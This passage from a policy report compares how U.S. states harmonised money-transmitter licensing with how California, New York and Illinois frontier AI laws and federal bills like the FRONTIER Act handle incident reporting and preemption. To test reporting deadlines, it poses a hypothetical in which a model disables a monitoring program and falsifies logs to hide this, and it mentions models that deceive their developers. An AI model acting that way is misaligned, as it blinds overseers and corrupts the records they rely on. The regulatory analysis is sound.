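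New York could reduce that risk by sending most states a short notice with the developer's name, the type of danger and any urgent precautions. Officials with a specific need could read the full report at DFS without taking a copy. California and Illinois could get fuller access, since they already receive similar reports. This would lose some of the benefit of a second reader, because officials who see only a notice can't spot errors in the full report.

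Sharing also cannot help with incidents that developers don't have to report. Nobody was reported hurt in the July break-in, so it might be reportable only under the state laws' provision on models that deceive their developers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that recent assessments have found state laws potentially ill-equipped for such events. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly and reported it to the European Commission's AI Office.

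American officials could also get such information under European law. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act lets European regulators exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. If DFS qualified and signed one, European regulators could tell it about an incident at a company in San Francisco. The AI Act contains its own confidentiality terms, whereas American states would be borrowing terms that Congress wrote for lenders.

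## Model laws and uniform standards

A shared review of Calder's application saves work only on the requirements that states have in common. Reformers have tried to make more of the requirements uniform by writing model laws and asking every state legislature to pass them. Since 2000 they have written three, two for money transmission and one for virtual currency.

The Uniform Law Commission, made up of lawyers, judges and legislators appointed by the states, drafts laws that every state can pass. It approved the Uniform Money Services Act in 2000. Vermont enacted the act in 2001 and Washington in 2003. In August 2004 the commission added reciprocity among the states that adopted it, according to MTRA, the association of money transmitter regulators. If a company held a license in one of those states, another could let it operate without a full second application. Reciprocity does little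 until many states join, and the University of San Francisco's *From UMSA to MTMA and Beyond* counts only twelve adoptions.

The commission's Uniform Regulation of Virtual-Currency Businesses Act followed in 2017, two years after the BitLicense, and was easier on small companies. A business handling up to $5,000 a year was exempt, one handling up to $35,000 only had to register, and larger ones needed a license. Almost no states adopted it. Louisiana based a licensing law on it in 2020. The Rhode Island General Assembly passed the companion act, the *Uniform Supplemental Commercial Law for the Uniform Regulation of Virtual-Currency Businesses Act* (2019), which covers customers' rights in coins that a company holds for them.

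CSBS released the Money Transmission Modernization Act (MTMA) on September 9, 2021. CSBS (2021) said the aim was to replace 50 sets of state rules. By November 17, 2026, 31 states had enacted it in full or in part, according to CSBS (2026).

| | Uniform Money Services Act | Virtual-Currency Businesses Act | MTMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 2000 | 2017 | 2021 |
| Author | Uniform Law Commission | Uniform Law Commission | CSBS, with an industry working group |
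| Covers | Money transmitters, check cashers, currency exchangers | Virtual currency businesses | Money transmitters, with an optional article on virtual currency |
| Adoption | Twelve states | Louisiana in substance; companion act in Rhode Island | Thirty-one states, in full or in part |

The figure of thirty-one overstates adoption of the MTMA because it includes partial versions. CSBS's *2022-2026 Money Transmission Modernization Act Proposed and Enacted Legislation* (2026) describes the statutes of 22 states as full versions: Arizona's in 2022, seven more in 2023, nine in 2024 and five in 2025. The partial adoptions vary a great deal. Utah, for example, is on the list because it changed the ownership percentages that decide who controls a licensee. Of the five states whose rules Lo compared in 2016, Texas and Illinois have full versions, California has parts, and New York and Florida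 are not on the list.

CSBS also reports that transmitters licensed in at least one adopting state account for 99 percent of the industry's activity. That figure is almost no evidence of uniformity, because it includes all the business of a company licensed in Arizona and 48 other places, even its business in New York.

### Why states took up the MTMA

Still, 22 full adoptions in four years is much faster than 12 in two decades. One likely reason is that the officials who enforce the law wrote it. A state banking commissioner can bring a bill to the legislature and testify for it, while the Uniform Law Commission has no state department to do this.

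Regulators needed industry's help to write the model law, however. According to CSBS's *The Model Money Transmission Modernization Act Frequently Asked Questions*, a group of state officials published a first draft in September 2019, but the comments showed that states and companies disagreed on too many issues to proceed. CSBS then set up a group of regulators and industry experts, which met weekly and wrote a new text. Vixio's *U.S. Unveils Uniform Law To Standardize State Money Transmission Rules* lists the Money Services Round Table, which had backed California's 2010 law, among the trade groups consulted.

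Industry participation doesn't guarantee adoption either. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency lobbying group, worked on the 2017 act. In a letter to the drafting committee that May, Van Valkenburgh (2017) referred to a policy consensus already reached and offered only line edits, some of them critical to the group's full support. Almost no states adopted the act despite this cooperation.

The MTMA's optional article on virtual currency is a closer comparison, since it has the same authors and date as the rest of the text. Cooley notes that, unlike the rest, it did not come from a consensus in the working group, and by 2024 only Maine, Minnesota and North Dakota had adopted it. That seems to be good evidence that the bargain with industry mattered, but the subject alone might explain why neither text was widely adopted. Both concern virtual currency, and states disagree about whether to license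 that business at all. Wyoming and New Hampshire exempt it from their money transmitter laws.

The threat of federal action explains when the CSBS approved the MTMA better than it explains why states adopted it. In 2018 the Treasury supported a national charter for financial technology companies. It also recommended that Congress act if the states had not achieved meaningful harmonization within three years, as National Law Review reported. The CSBS board approved the MTMA in August 2021, a month after the three years ran out. Yet 21 of the 22 full adoptions came in 2023 or later. By then the charter had stalled and Congress had not acted, so a Kansas legislator voting in 2024, for example, had little reason to fear federal intervention.

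More companies also wanted a single text than in 2000. CSBS says the number of transmitters licensed in 40 or more states more than doubled after 2015. Three model laws are too few to measure how much each cause contributed. The MTMA's drafting history does show that a text written by regulators alone stalled, and that the version they negotiated with companies passed.

### What the model requires

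The core of the MTMA is a set of financial rules that a company can work out from its own accounts. A licensee's tangible net worth, meaning its assets minus its debts and minus intangible assets such as goodwill, must be at least $100,000 or a percentage of its total assets, whichever is greater. The percentage is 3 percent of the first $100 million, 2 percent of the next $900 million and 0.5 percent of anything above $1 billion. A company with $500 million in assets therefore needs

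3% × $100 million + 2% × $400 million = $3 million + $8 million = $11 million.

CSBS's 2019 draft set a flat 3 percent with the same $100,000 minimum. The largest companies gained most from the change. The last row of the table uses $5.75 billion, the average that the ten largest providers of stored balances held for their customers in mid-2024.

| Total assets | 2019 draft | MTMA | MTMA requirement as a share of assets |
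|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $100,000 | $100,000 | 5% |
| $500 million | $15 million | $11 million | 2.2% |
| $5.75 billion | $172.5 million | $44.75 million | 0.8% |

Companies joined the drafting, and the requirement for big companies then fell by about three quarters, as capture would produce. But there is a reasonable case for the reduction, because a large transmitter keeps most of its assets in cash and Treasury bills, which rarely lose value, and the losses that net worth has to absorb come mainly from running the business. The draft raised the question of a small business exemption. The final text instead lets a regulator excuse any company "for good cause shown", which could help Calder if it knew to ask.

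The bond must equal what a company owes customers in the state on an average day, with a minimum of $100,000 and a maximum of $500,000. A company whose tangible net worth exceeds a tenth of its assets needs only the minimum. The cap limits how much the bond can repay customers if a company fails. A $500,000 bond would have covered less than a third of what Sigue owed its California customers, but its actual bonds there were worth several times the debt. According to CSBS's list, California adopted the model law's net worth rule but not its bond formula, which left Sigue's customers there better off.

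The MTMA relies more on reserves, the permissible investments that a licensee must hold against customers' money. Cash, insured deposits and Treasury securities count in full, while the law caps riskier assets such as commercial paper. It excludes shares and loans to affiliated companies, which many states used to accept. If the licensee fails, it holds the reserves in trust for its customers, which answers Awrey's worry that customers would have to compete with other creditors.

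The model law also defines who controls a company, and therefore whom regulators must investigate. Anyone who can vote 25 percent of a company's shares controls it. The law presumes that a holder of 10 percent also has control, but a passive investor can rebut the presumption by attesting that it has no say in management. Relatives' holdings count together, so a founder can't stay below a threshold by giving shares to a brother-in-law.

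A regulator has 120 days to decide on a license and 60 days to decide on a change of control, and if it misses the deadline, approval takes effect automatically. This is firmer than the BitLicense's deadline but has the same weakness. The clock starts only when the regulator finds the application complete, and the regulator can extend the 120-day period for good cause.

### How uniformity leaks

States rarely adopt a model law in full. Maine kept a fixed bond in place of the model's formula, and Connecticut still lets transmitters count gold as a reserve. The model has a company update its list of local agents once a quarter, but Vermont requires 30 days' notice of any change and $25 for each new location. Kansas requires a renewal application more than 30 days before a license expires, while the model requires only a fee. None of these differences would put Calder out of business, but each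 adds an entry to its compliance calendar and another chance to miss a requirement.

A law counted as a "full" adoption can still leave out parts of the model. CSBS lists Colorado's 2025 law as a full adoption, but the summary of the bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Money Transmission Modernization Act*, says it enacts the model "in part". The bill covers payroll processing but exempts processors that act as the employer's agent, as long as the employer still owes the wages if the agent fails to pay them.

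State laws have diverged most on payroll, and states have kept changing their rules after adopting the model. Nevada passed a full version in 2023 and exempted payroll companies two years later. Minnesota did the same within a year. Nebraska now exempts payroll companies with fewer than 20 employees, or with fewer than 50 Nebraska residents on their payrolls, as long as nobody in charge has a felony conviction. In Michigan, legislators introduced two full versions in 2026, one covering payroll processors and the other exempting them.

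The model law leaves a similar gap on virtual currency. It made the subject optional, and most states that adopted the law left that part out, including Virginia, Mississippi and Colorado in 2025. South Dakota has a single provision, which requires a company to hold the same coins it owes. Texas treats stablecoins, virtual currencies whose value is fixed to something like the dollar, as money. Vermont left out the model's virtual currency article but wrote its own rules, which limit each customer to $1,000 a day in cash transactions at virtual currency kiosks, according to Cooley.

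States that pass identical text can still interpret it differently. CSBS's *Tangible Net Worth and Virtual Currency* (2025) gives the example of a company with $39 million in assets, including $25 million in bitcoin and $5 million in litecoin, and $15.1 million in debts. The company needs a tangible net worth of $1.17 million. Accounting rules treat virtual currency as intangible, but the company owes some of those coins to customers. The model law doesn't say how to account for that, so three examiners could apply the same sentence and reach very different results.

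| How the examiner treats virtual currency | Tangible net worth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts none of it | $23.4 million | Passes easily |
| Subtracts only coins the company does not owe to customers | $0.9 million | Fails by $270,000 |
| Subtracts all of it | −$6.6 million | Looks insolvent |

The strictest reading would penalize a company for holding a bitcoin for every bitcoin it owes, which is what customers want. CSBS chose the middle reading. Its guidance applies only if the company holds coins of the same currency as the debt, free of any other claim.

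That document, approved in May 2025, was an early product of a process that is now regular. Companies and examiners submit questions about the model law on a form, CSBS staff and committees of state regulators consider them, and some lead to published guidance. The next two answers, in spring 2026, dealt with stablecoins, which the 2025 guidance had left out, and with leases. The lease question is whether a company that rents an office should treat its right to use the building, which it records as an asset, as tangible. *CSBS Issues MTMA Guidance on Stablecoins and ROU Leases* (2026), by the compliance consultancy FS Vector, says the guidance applies to companies licensed in any state that has adopted the model law in full or in part.

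CSBS cannot make a state follow its guidance. It tells states that they "should" use their general power to interpret their own laws, and a commissioner who disagrees can ignore the guidance. A court could also read the statute differently. But a published worked example makes deviation visible. If an Iowa examiner subtracted all of a company's bitcoin, the company could cite the CSBS example and ask the examiner to explain the difference.

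### How the AI texts converged

No commission or association wrote a model law for frontier AI. California passed SB 53, and other states copied it with changes. New York's legislature had approved a quite different bill in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53. New York's bill applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computation for training. Its threshold for harm was 100 deaths or serious injuries, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

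By the final version of March 2026, New York had adopted California's revenue test and California's threshold of more than 50 people, cut the maximum fines by 90%, and dropped its prohibition. It kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added a disclosure statement and a fee.

Illinois then adopted the definitions that California and New York now shared, along with New York's deadline and registration requirement, and added an annual audit.

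Illinois signed its frontier AI law a little over nine months after California. It took nearly two years for any state besides Arizona to adopt the MTMA in full. The comparison is a bit unfair, since three states are easier to align than thirty-one and only a handful of companies had to be satisfied. The White House was also threatening to override state AI laws, which gave the states a reason to look consistent. Still, states can copy one another's laws quickly without a drafting body, at least when only the first few are involved.

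Agreement among the states meant dropping the ban on unreasonable risk, the one provision that would have required officials to judge a model. To enforce it, New York would have had to decide how much risk was reasonable. The provisions common to all three laws can be enforced without that decision, and they mostly specify who must file, when, and about what.

### One incident under three laws

Small differences remain even in the filing rules. Suppose that in 2027 a large frontier developer with users in all three states finds that one of its models switched off a monitoring program during ordinary use inside the company and wrote false log entries to hide this. Nobody is hurt. An engineer notices something odd in the logs at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1. By 9 a.m. on Wednesday the team has enough evidence to justify believing that the model did it on its own, but suspects a software bug and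 keeps looking. At 9 a.m. on Friday it rules out the bug.

| State | When the clock probably starts | Report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Wednesday, when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | Saturday, March 6, 9 a.m. | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| New York | Friday, when the developer knows or reasonably believes it | Monday, March 8, 9 a.m. | DFS |
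| California | Friday, on discovery | Saturday, March 20 | Office of Emergency Services |

Illinois and New York both allow 72 hours, but a developer that is slow to accept its own evidence gets two more days in New York. Officials there might reject that reading and argue that any sensible team would have believed the evidence by Wednesday. California could argue that discovery happened on Monday, which would make its report due on March 16. A careful developer would avoid these disputes with little extra effort by sending all three reports by Saturday morning.

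Deciding whether the developer has to report at all is harder. The three laws cover a model that deceives its developer only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. One developer might report the incident because a model able to hide from its monitors could also hide something far worse. Another might not, because the program the model switched off only tracked computing costs. California could accept that explanation and Illinois reject it, though their laws use nearly the same words, so a company could still be unsure whether the common deadline applies.

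### What a common text can settle

The most important rule in money transmission can be checked with arithmetic. If examiners in Texas and Iowa check Calder's reserves on the same day, they should get the same answer, and if they don't, one of them has made a mistake that the other can find. The rule still needs some interpretation, as the bitcoin example shows, but once regulators have settled that, anyone can apply it.

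States could adopt uniform standards for much of AI regulation. They could agree on how to count training computation, including failed runs and the computation used to generate synthetic training data. They could use the same incident form and the same rule for when the reporting deadline starts to run. They could also require every framework to name the tests a developer will run before each release, the person who can stop a release, and the employees who have access to the model's weights. An auditor in any state could then check whether the tests took place and whether the named person signed off.

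Examiners could still disagree about whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that gives a beginner "meaningful help" in making a biological weapon. In its test, people without the model complete 25 percent of the steps of a harmless stand-in procedure, and people with it complete 40 percent. An examiner in New York might think 15 points is meaningful, while one in California might say that a beginner who fails most of the steps still has no weapon. The developer's records could not settle which of them is right. Federal and state bank examiners had the same trouble when they rated the quality of management.

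Legislators could replace the judgment with a number, for example by barring release if the test shows a gain of more than 10 points. Every state would then reach the same result, but nobody knows whether 10 points is the right limit or whether the test predicts what a real attacker could do. CSBS could move from a flat 3 percent to a sliding scale with some confidence because decades of company accounts and failures show roughly how transmitters lose money. There is no record of AI catastrophes to check a safety threshold against, and it would be far better never to have one. If thirty states adopted the same wrong number, they would all miss the same danger, whereas some might catch it if each state judged for itself.

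CSBS's guidance process is easier to borrow than its formulas. The agencies that receive incident reports could jointly publish worked examples, such as a model that hides a small error, one that disables a cost tracker and one that disables a safety monitor, and say which of these a developer must report. The examples would narrow the disagreement but not end it, and officials could revise them as models change without asking three legislatures to amend their laws. They would work best if the attorneys general took part, since an attorney general who had never agreed to an example could still sue a developer that followed it.

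## Federal minimums, size thresholds and preemption

California, New York and Illinois can agree on which AI incidents a developer must report, but they can't make a fourth state join them. Congress can set a minimum that all states must meet and may exceed (a federal floor) or a standard that states may not exceed (a federal ceiling). A ceiling relies on preemption, the principle that valid federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Federal officials have tried several versions of both in finance.

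### A federal minimum for mortgage loan officers

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a mortgage broker who lost a license for fraud in one state could often start again in another. In July 2008 Congress passed the Secure and Fair Enforcement for Mortgage Licensing Act, or SAFE Act. It required every state to license the people who take mortgage applications and negotiate loans, and to do so through NMLS, so that regulators in Indiana could see a revocation in Ohio.

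The act requires applicants, at a minimum, to submit fingerprints, take 20 hours of classes and score at least 75 percent on a written test. States must refuse anyone convicted of a felony in the past seven years, or ever convicted of a felony involving fraud or money laundering. States can add requirements, and many have added classes on their own mortgage laws.

States had one year to pass a conforming law, or two if their legislature met every other year. If a state didn't pass one, the federal housing department would license loan officers there itself. Almost every state passed a law during its 2009 session, and the rest soon followed. Neither the housing department nor the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which took over the role in 2011, ever had to run a state's licensing.

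Congress had tried persuasion alone with money transmitters in 1994, and only twelve jurisdictions adopted the uniform act that followed. Mortgage licensing had other advantages in 2009 besides the federal backstop. Lenders had few defenders, and state regulators had already built NMLS and drafted a model law for legislatures to copy. But the backstop also let commissioners warn legislators that the federal government would otherwise take over the state's licensing, an argument nobody could make in 1994.

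The act only requires loan officers at banks to register, so someone who fails the licensing test can still sell mortgages at a bank. Until Congress created a temporary permission in 2018, a loan officer who moved from a bank to a nonbank lender often had to stop work while the state processed a license.

### The $10 billion line for stablecoins

Suppose Calder issues a digital dollar that its customers can send abroad. Under the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on July 18, 2025, Calder must hold a dollar of cash, short-term Treasury securities or similar assets for every coin and may not pay interest to coin holders. Who supervises the company depends on its size.

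If Calder has no more than $10 billion of coins outstanding, it can choose a state regulator, provided that the state's rules are "substantially similar" to the federal ones. Each state certifies that its rules meet this test, and a committee of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation reviews the certification. Calder can then serve customers in other states on the same terms as a federally licensed issuer. This system combines mutual recognition with a federal minimum standard, which should limit the race to weak rules that worries regulators in Europe.

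If Calder grows past $10 billion, it has 360 days to move to federal rules, which its state regulator and a federal one enforce together. If it doesn't move, it must get a waiver or stop issuing new coins until it falls below $10 billion. The act makes the waiver easier to get in states that already supervised stablecoins, chiefly New York. When the act passed, only Tether's and Circle's coins were clearly over the threshold.

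Federal agencies had until July 18, 2026 to write the detailed rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, proposed its main rules in February 2026, and the Treasury proposed its principles for judging state regimes that spring. The act takes effect by January 18, 2027, and states then have a year to submit their first certifications. It is therefore too early to know how strict the committee will be or whether issuers will deliberately stay just under $10 billion.

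The state AI laws exempt smaller developers from most duties, whereas a small stablecoin issuer has the same basic duties as a large one but a different supervisor.

### A federal charter instead of state licenses

A company with a national bank charter generally needs no state money transmitter licenses. In December 2016 the OCC proposed a charter for financial technology companies that lend or make payments without taking deposits, and it began accepting applications on July 31, 2018. With one, Calder could have replaced 49 state regulators with a single federal supervisor.

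New York's DFS sued in 2017, but a judge dismissed the case because the OCC had not yet made a decision. DFS sued again in September 2018, arguing that the National Bank Act allows charters only for companies in "the business of banking" and that this business requires taking deposits. A federal district judge agreed in 2019 and blocked the charter nationwide for companies that do not take deposits.

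In June 2021 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit threw out that ruling without deciding the deposit question. No company without deposits had applied, so the court found DFS's fears of losing authority and supervisory fees too speculative to support a lawsuit. The OCC had won, but no company ever received the charter. A start-up had little reason to pay for an application when a court might void the charter.

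The OCC has had more success with national trust charters, an older type of charter for companies that hold customers' assets. On December 12, 2025 it conditionally approved five virtual currency companies (BitGo, Circle, Fidelity Digital Assets, Paxos and Ripple), and more followed in 2026. At least four of the five already held a license or charter from New York. Paxos and Fidelity applied to convert their New York charters into national ones, so New York would stop supervising them and lose their fees.

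A federal alternative thus attracts companies that have already paid for state compliance and want to stop repeating it. It also makes the OCC and the states compete for fees from the same companies. Nobody has proposed a choice between state and federal licensing for AI developers, who do not have licenses now.

### Attacking state AI laws without replacing them

The federal government first tried to stop state AI laws without offering a federal standard in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied part of a federal broadband fund to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

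An executive order alone cannot displace a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal statute displaces it, and Congress has passed no frontier AI statute that a state law could conflict with. The government could argue that a state is regulating commerce beyond its borders, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument against a California law on how farmers in other states raise pigs. A year after the order, California's frontier law was still in force, and New York's and Illinois's were weeks from taking effect.

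### From a three-year ban to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered federal duties in exchange for preempting state law. The draft would have barred states from regulating frontier model development for three years, unless Congress extended the ban. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that the draft would have exempted laws of general application and rules that apply after a model's release, but could have overridden the three state frontier laws.

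In return, the draft would have given developers duties much like those in the states, with higher penalties. The draft's penalty was $1 million per violation per day, compared with state caps of $1 million to $3 million, according to the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. A developer that hid an incident for 30 days could owe up to $30 million under the draft and up to $1 million for a first violation in New York. State attorneys general could also have enforced the federal law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) called this "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers". A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

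After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and the House referred it to two committees on July 23. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

The bill's text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is stricter than the state laws on several points.

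| | State frontier laws | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable only if it leads to injury, death or a larger catastrophe | Reportable in itself |
| Outside review | Illinois only: yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own framework | The same kind of audit, plus a judgment of whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate |
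| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders from the Commerce secretary |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million to $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order |

The laboratory with $80 million in revenue that escapes the state penalties would count as a large developer under this bill if it had spent $1 billion on AI over three years. This spending test is close to the one Ball and Ramakrishnan favored. But a laboratory with no revenue would still not qualify, however much it spent.

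A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the program and could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. That is a serious weakness if developers keep getting more ability from less training computation, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. The strongest models could then fall outside the law, and regulators would have to ask Congress to bring them back. The bill does reach some smaller models in an emergency, because an order against one model also covers later models trained largely on its outputs.

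### Licensing the reviewers

The FRONTIER Act licenses independent verification organizations, the private bodies that review developers, rather than the developers themselves. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months would have to hire one. Unlike an Illinois auditor, the reviewer would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for each model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

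Each reviewer would submit its methods to the under secretary, who could grant a license only after finding the reviewer independent of the AI industry. A reviewer would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give reviewers a reason to be strict, which auditors normally lack when developers choose and pay them. The bill also makes reviewers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they engaged in willful misconduct, so the main risk to a careless reviewer would be losing its license.

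*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects to the bill's preemption and to its lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft had included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Americans for Responsible Innovation also argues that government should do the reviewing at first, because no market of independent reviewers exists yet. The shortage of reviewers could be severe in the first year, since the bill gives the under secretary 180 days just to write the licensing rules.

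### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer uses it only internally. If the secretary issues a provisional order on March 1 and the developer asks for a hearing on March 10, the secretary must decide within 30 days, by April 9, and has the burden of justifying the order. The provisional order expires on April 15 unless the secretary replaces it with a final one. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires new findings.

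The developer can't go to court until there is a final order, except on constitutional claims, so it could lose its main product for six weeks before a judge looked at the case. That is still better protection than the company had under the June 2026 export controls. The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still cite another reason, such as foreign competition.

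### The ceiling in the FRONTIER Act

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It has no expiry date, unlike the June draft. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and decide what their own agencies buy. California's protections for AI whistleblowers would probably survive too, since they fall outside the three areas.

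The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit on the first day, because California could argue that a law in force since January 2026 imposes nothing new. The summary shows what Trahan's office intended, but a judge would start with the text.

The bill would also block state licensing of AI developers. Its definition of audits includes any state requirement to obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" as a condition of developing or releasing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. New York could not turn its registration requirement into a license and would probably lose the requirement itself.

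The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers more companies than its duties do. The duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the clause protects any company that builds or owns an AI model. If a developer trained a dangerous model with half that computation, the Act would impose no reporting duty on it, and no state could impose one either.

### From ceiling to floor

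On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a revised summary that changes the clause to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the bill would survive. Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not released the full text by late November. Illinois could presumably keep its audits, and New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal one were longer.

The AI bill will need to say who decides whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. Under the GENIUS Act, a federal committee makes that decision before a state can supervise anyone. If the bill leaves it to the courts, a developer could comply with a state rule for years before getting a ruling, or risk ignoring it. Some rules are also hard to compare, since a duty to publish weapons-related tests and a ban on publishing them could both count as protective.

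On the same day as Trahan's summary, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which is unrelated to the mortgage law. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, a Utah Republican, praised the room it leaves for her state's own safeguards.

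Senate proposals differ. An outline from Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would send developers' risk reports to the Department of Homeland Security and preempt state laws on managing catastrophic risk. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. The Senate draft that would let the government block certain models is closer to product approval. Congress could combine that power with either a federal minimum that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not.

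| Proposal | New federal duties | Effect on state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 (removed by the Senate) | None | Suspended for ten years |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | None | Lawsuits and loss of some federal money |
| Blackburn outline | Safety protocols, transparency reports, regular reports to Homeland Security | Preempted |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Transparency, incident reports, outside review | Preempted for three years |
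| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The same, plus emergency orders | Preempted in three areas, with no expiry |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Similar, but full text unpublished | More protective laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Frameworks, incident reports, emergency power | Stronger laws survive |

### When a state accepts federal compliance

A federal minimum need not make developers file everything twice, because the state laws already let federal compliance replace some or all of their own requirements. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated rule meets the state's requirement by doing so, and violates California's law if it breaks the federal rule. The office must withdraw the designation if the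 federal rule no longer qualifies.

New York has a similar clause for incident reports, while the one in Illinois covers the state's whole act.

These clauses have had no effect so far because Congress has passed nothing for the states to accept. If it passed the FRONTIER Act with a federal floor, a developer might file one federal incident report instead of three state ones. California's emergency office could then lose its own copy, because California's law does not require the federal rule to send reports to the state. The bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive federal reports, so California could still get the information through its attorney general.

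The GENIUS Act requires states to show the federal government that their rules are good enough. Under the AI clauses, state officials instead judge whether the federal rule is good enough, and they can reverse that judgment if a later administration weakens the rule. They would lose that choice if federal law set a ceiling on state rules.

### Testing the case for a ceiling

The best argument for a federal ceiling is that a frontier model is one product, so a change required by California would also affect people in Ohio, who have no vote in California's elections. A floor would let all fifty states require changes, and their requirements could conflict. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act would prevent a "patchwork of state regulations".

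The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for large technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About 94 percent of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws of every kind. The group counted 131 enacted in 2025, but only California had a frontier law when it published the estimate. Even if the estimate is right, it provides little evidence about the effects of requiring a few laboratories to report incidents.

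Experience with money transmitters supports part of the argument. States that adopted the same model law still diverged on payroll companies and virtual currency, so a federal minimum would probably not keep AI rules uniform for long. But differing paperwork burdened small companies most, and frontier laws mostly exempt them. Duties that change the AI model itself would be a harder problem, though none of the three state laws now imposes any.

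Mortgage lending gives the strongest evidence against a federal ceiling. In 2004 an OCC ruling removed state protections without adding equal federal ones, and Di Maggio's study found that it led to riskier loan terms. In 2010 Congress made it harder for the OCC to override state consumer laws.

The FRONTIER Act would replace more of the state rules it removed, but not immediately. Its ban on state requirements would take effect on enactment, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and complete their first audits. If Congress passed the July version in March 2027 and courts read the ban to cover existing laws, California would lose its framework rule at once, but the federal one might not take effect until March 2028. The GENIUS Act avoided such a gap by giving agencies time to write rules before its requirements began.

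Federal supervisors have often been stricter than state ones. Federal bank examiners gave lower ratings than state examiners did, and complaints rose after the SEC handed oversight of midsized investment advisers to the states. Advocates of a ceiling can cite these findings, but the findings support strong federal supervision, which Congress can create with or without preemption. They would favor a ceiling only if state involvement weakened the federal supervisor. Alternating federal and state bank examinations had that effect because it cut federal visits, but state AI laws would not reduce what a federal office could do.

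### Testing the case for a floor

The best argument for a federal minimum that states can exceed is that a single regulator may fail, and nobody yet knows which AI rules work. President Biden's reporting requirement for large training runs lasted 15 months before President Trump revoked it. State laws would have kept some information flowing after such a change, and they could cover a developer that a federal threshold missed.

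The SAFE Act shows that a federal floor can bring every state up to a minimum standard within about two years while letting states set stricter rules. Its federal backstop would matter less for AI, because loan officers had to be licensed in each state where they worked, whereas Congress can impose duties directly on a handful of developers. A federal floor would mainly protect people in the 47 states without a frontier law, but it would also add a duty to report stolen model weights in the other three.

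The federal minimum for mortgage licensing also worked because loan officers can meet both federal and additional state requirements. A loan officer who must take 20 hours of classes under federal law can take three more for Oregon. AI developers can likewise comply with both federal and state rules on reporting deadlines, audits and security. Where two states' rules conflict outright, Congress would need to specify which one applies.

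States can also supply ideas that Congress adopts. The FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit closely follows Illinois's, including the ban on financial ties between developer and auditor. The idea spread quickly but has not yet been tested, since the first Illinois audits are not due until 2028.
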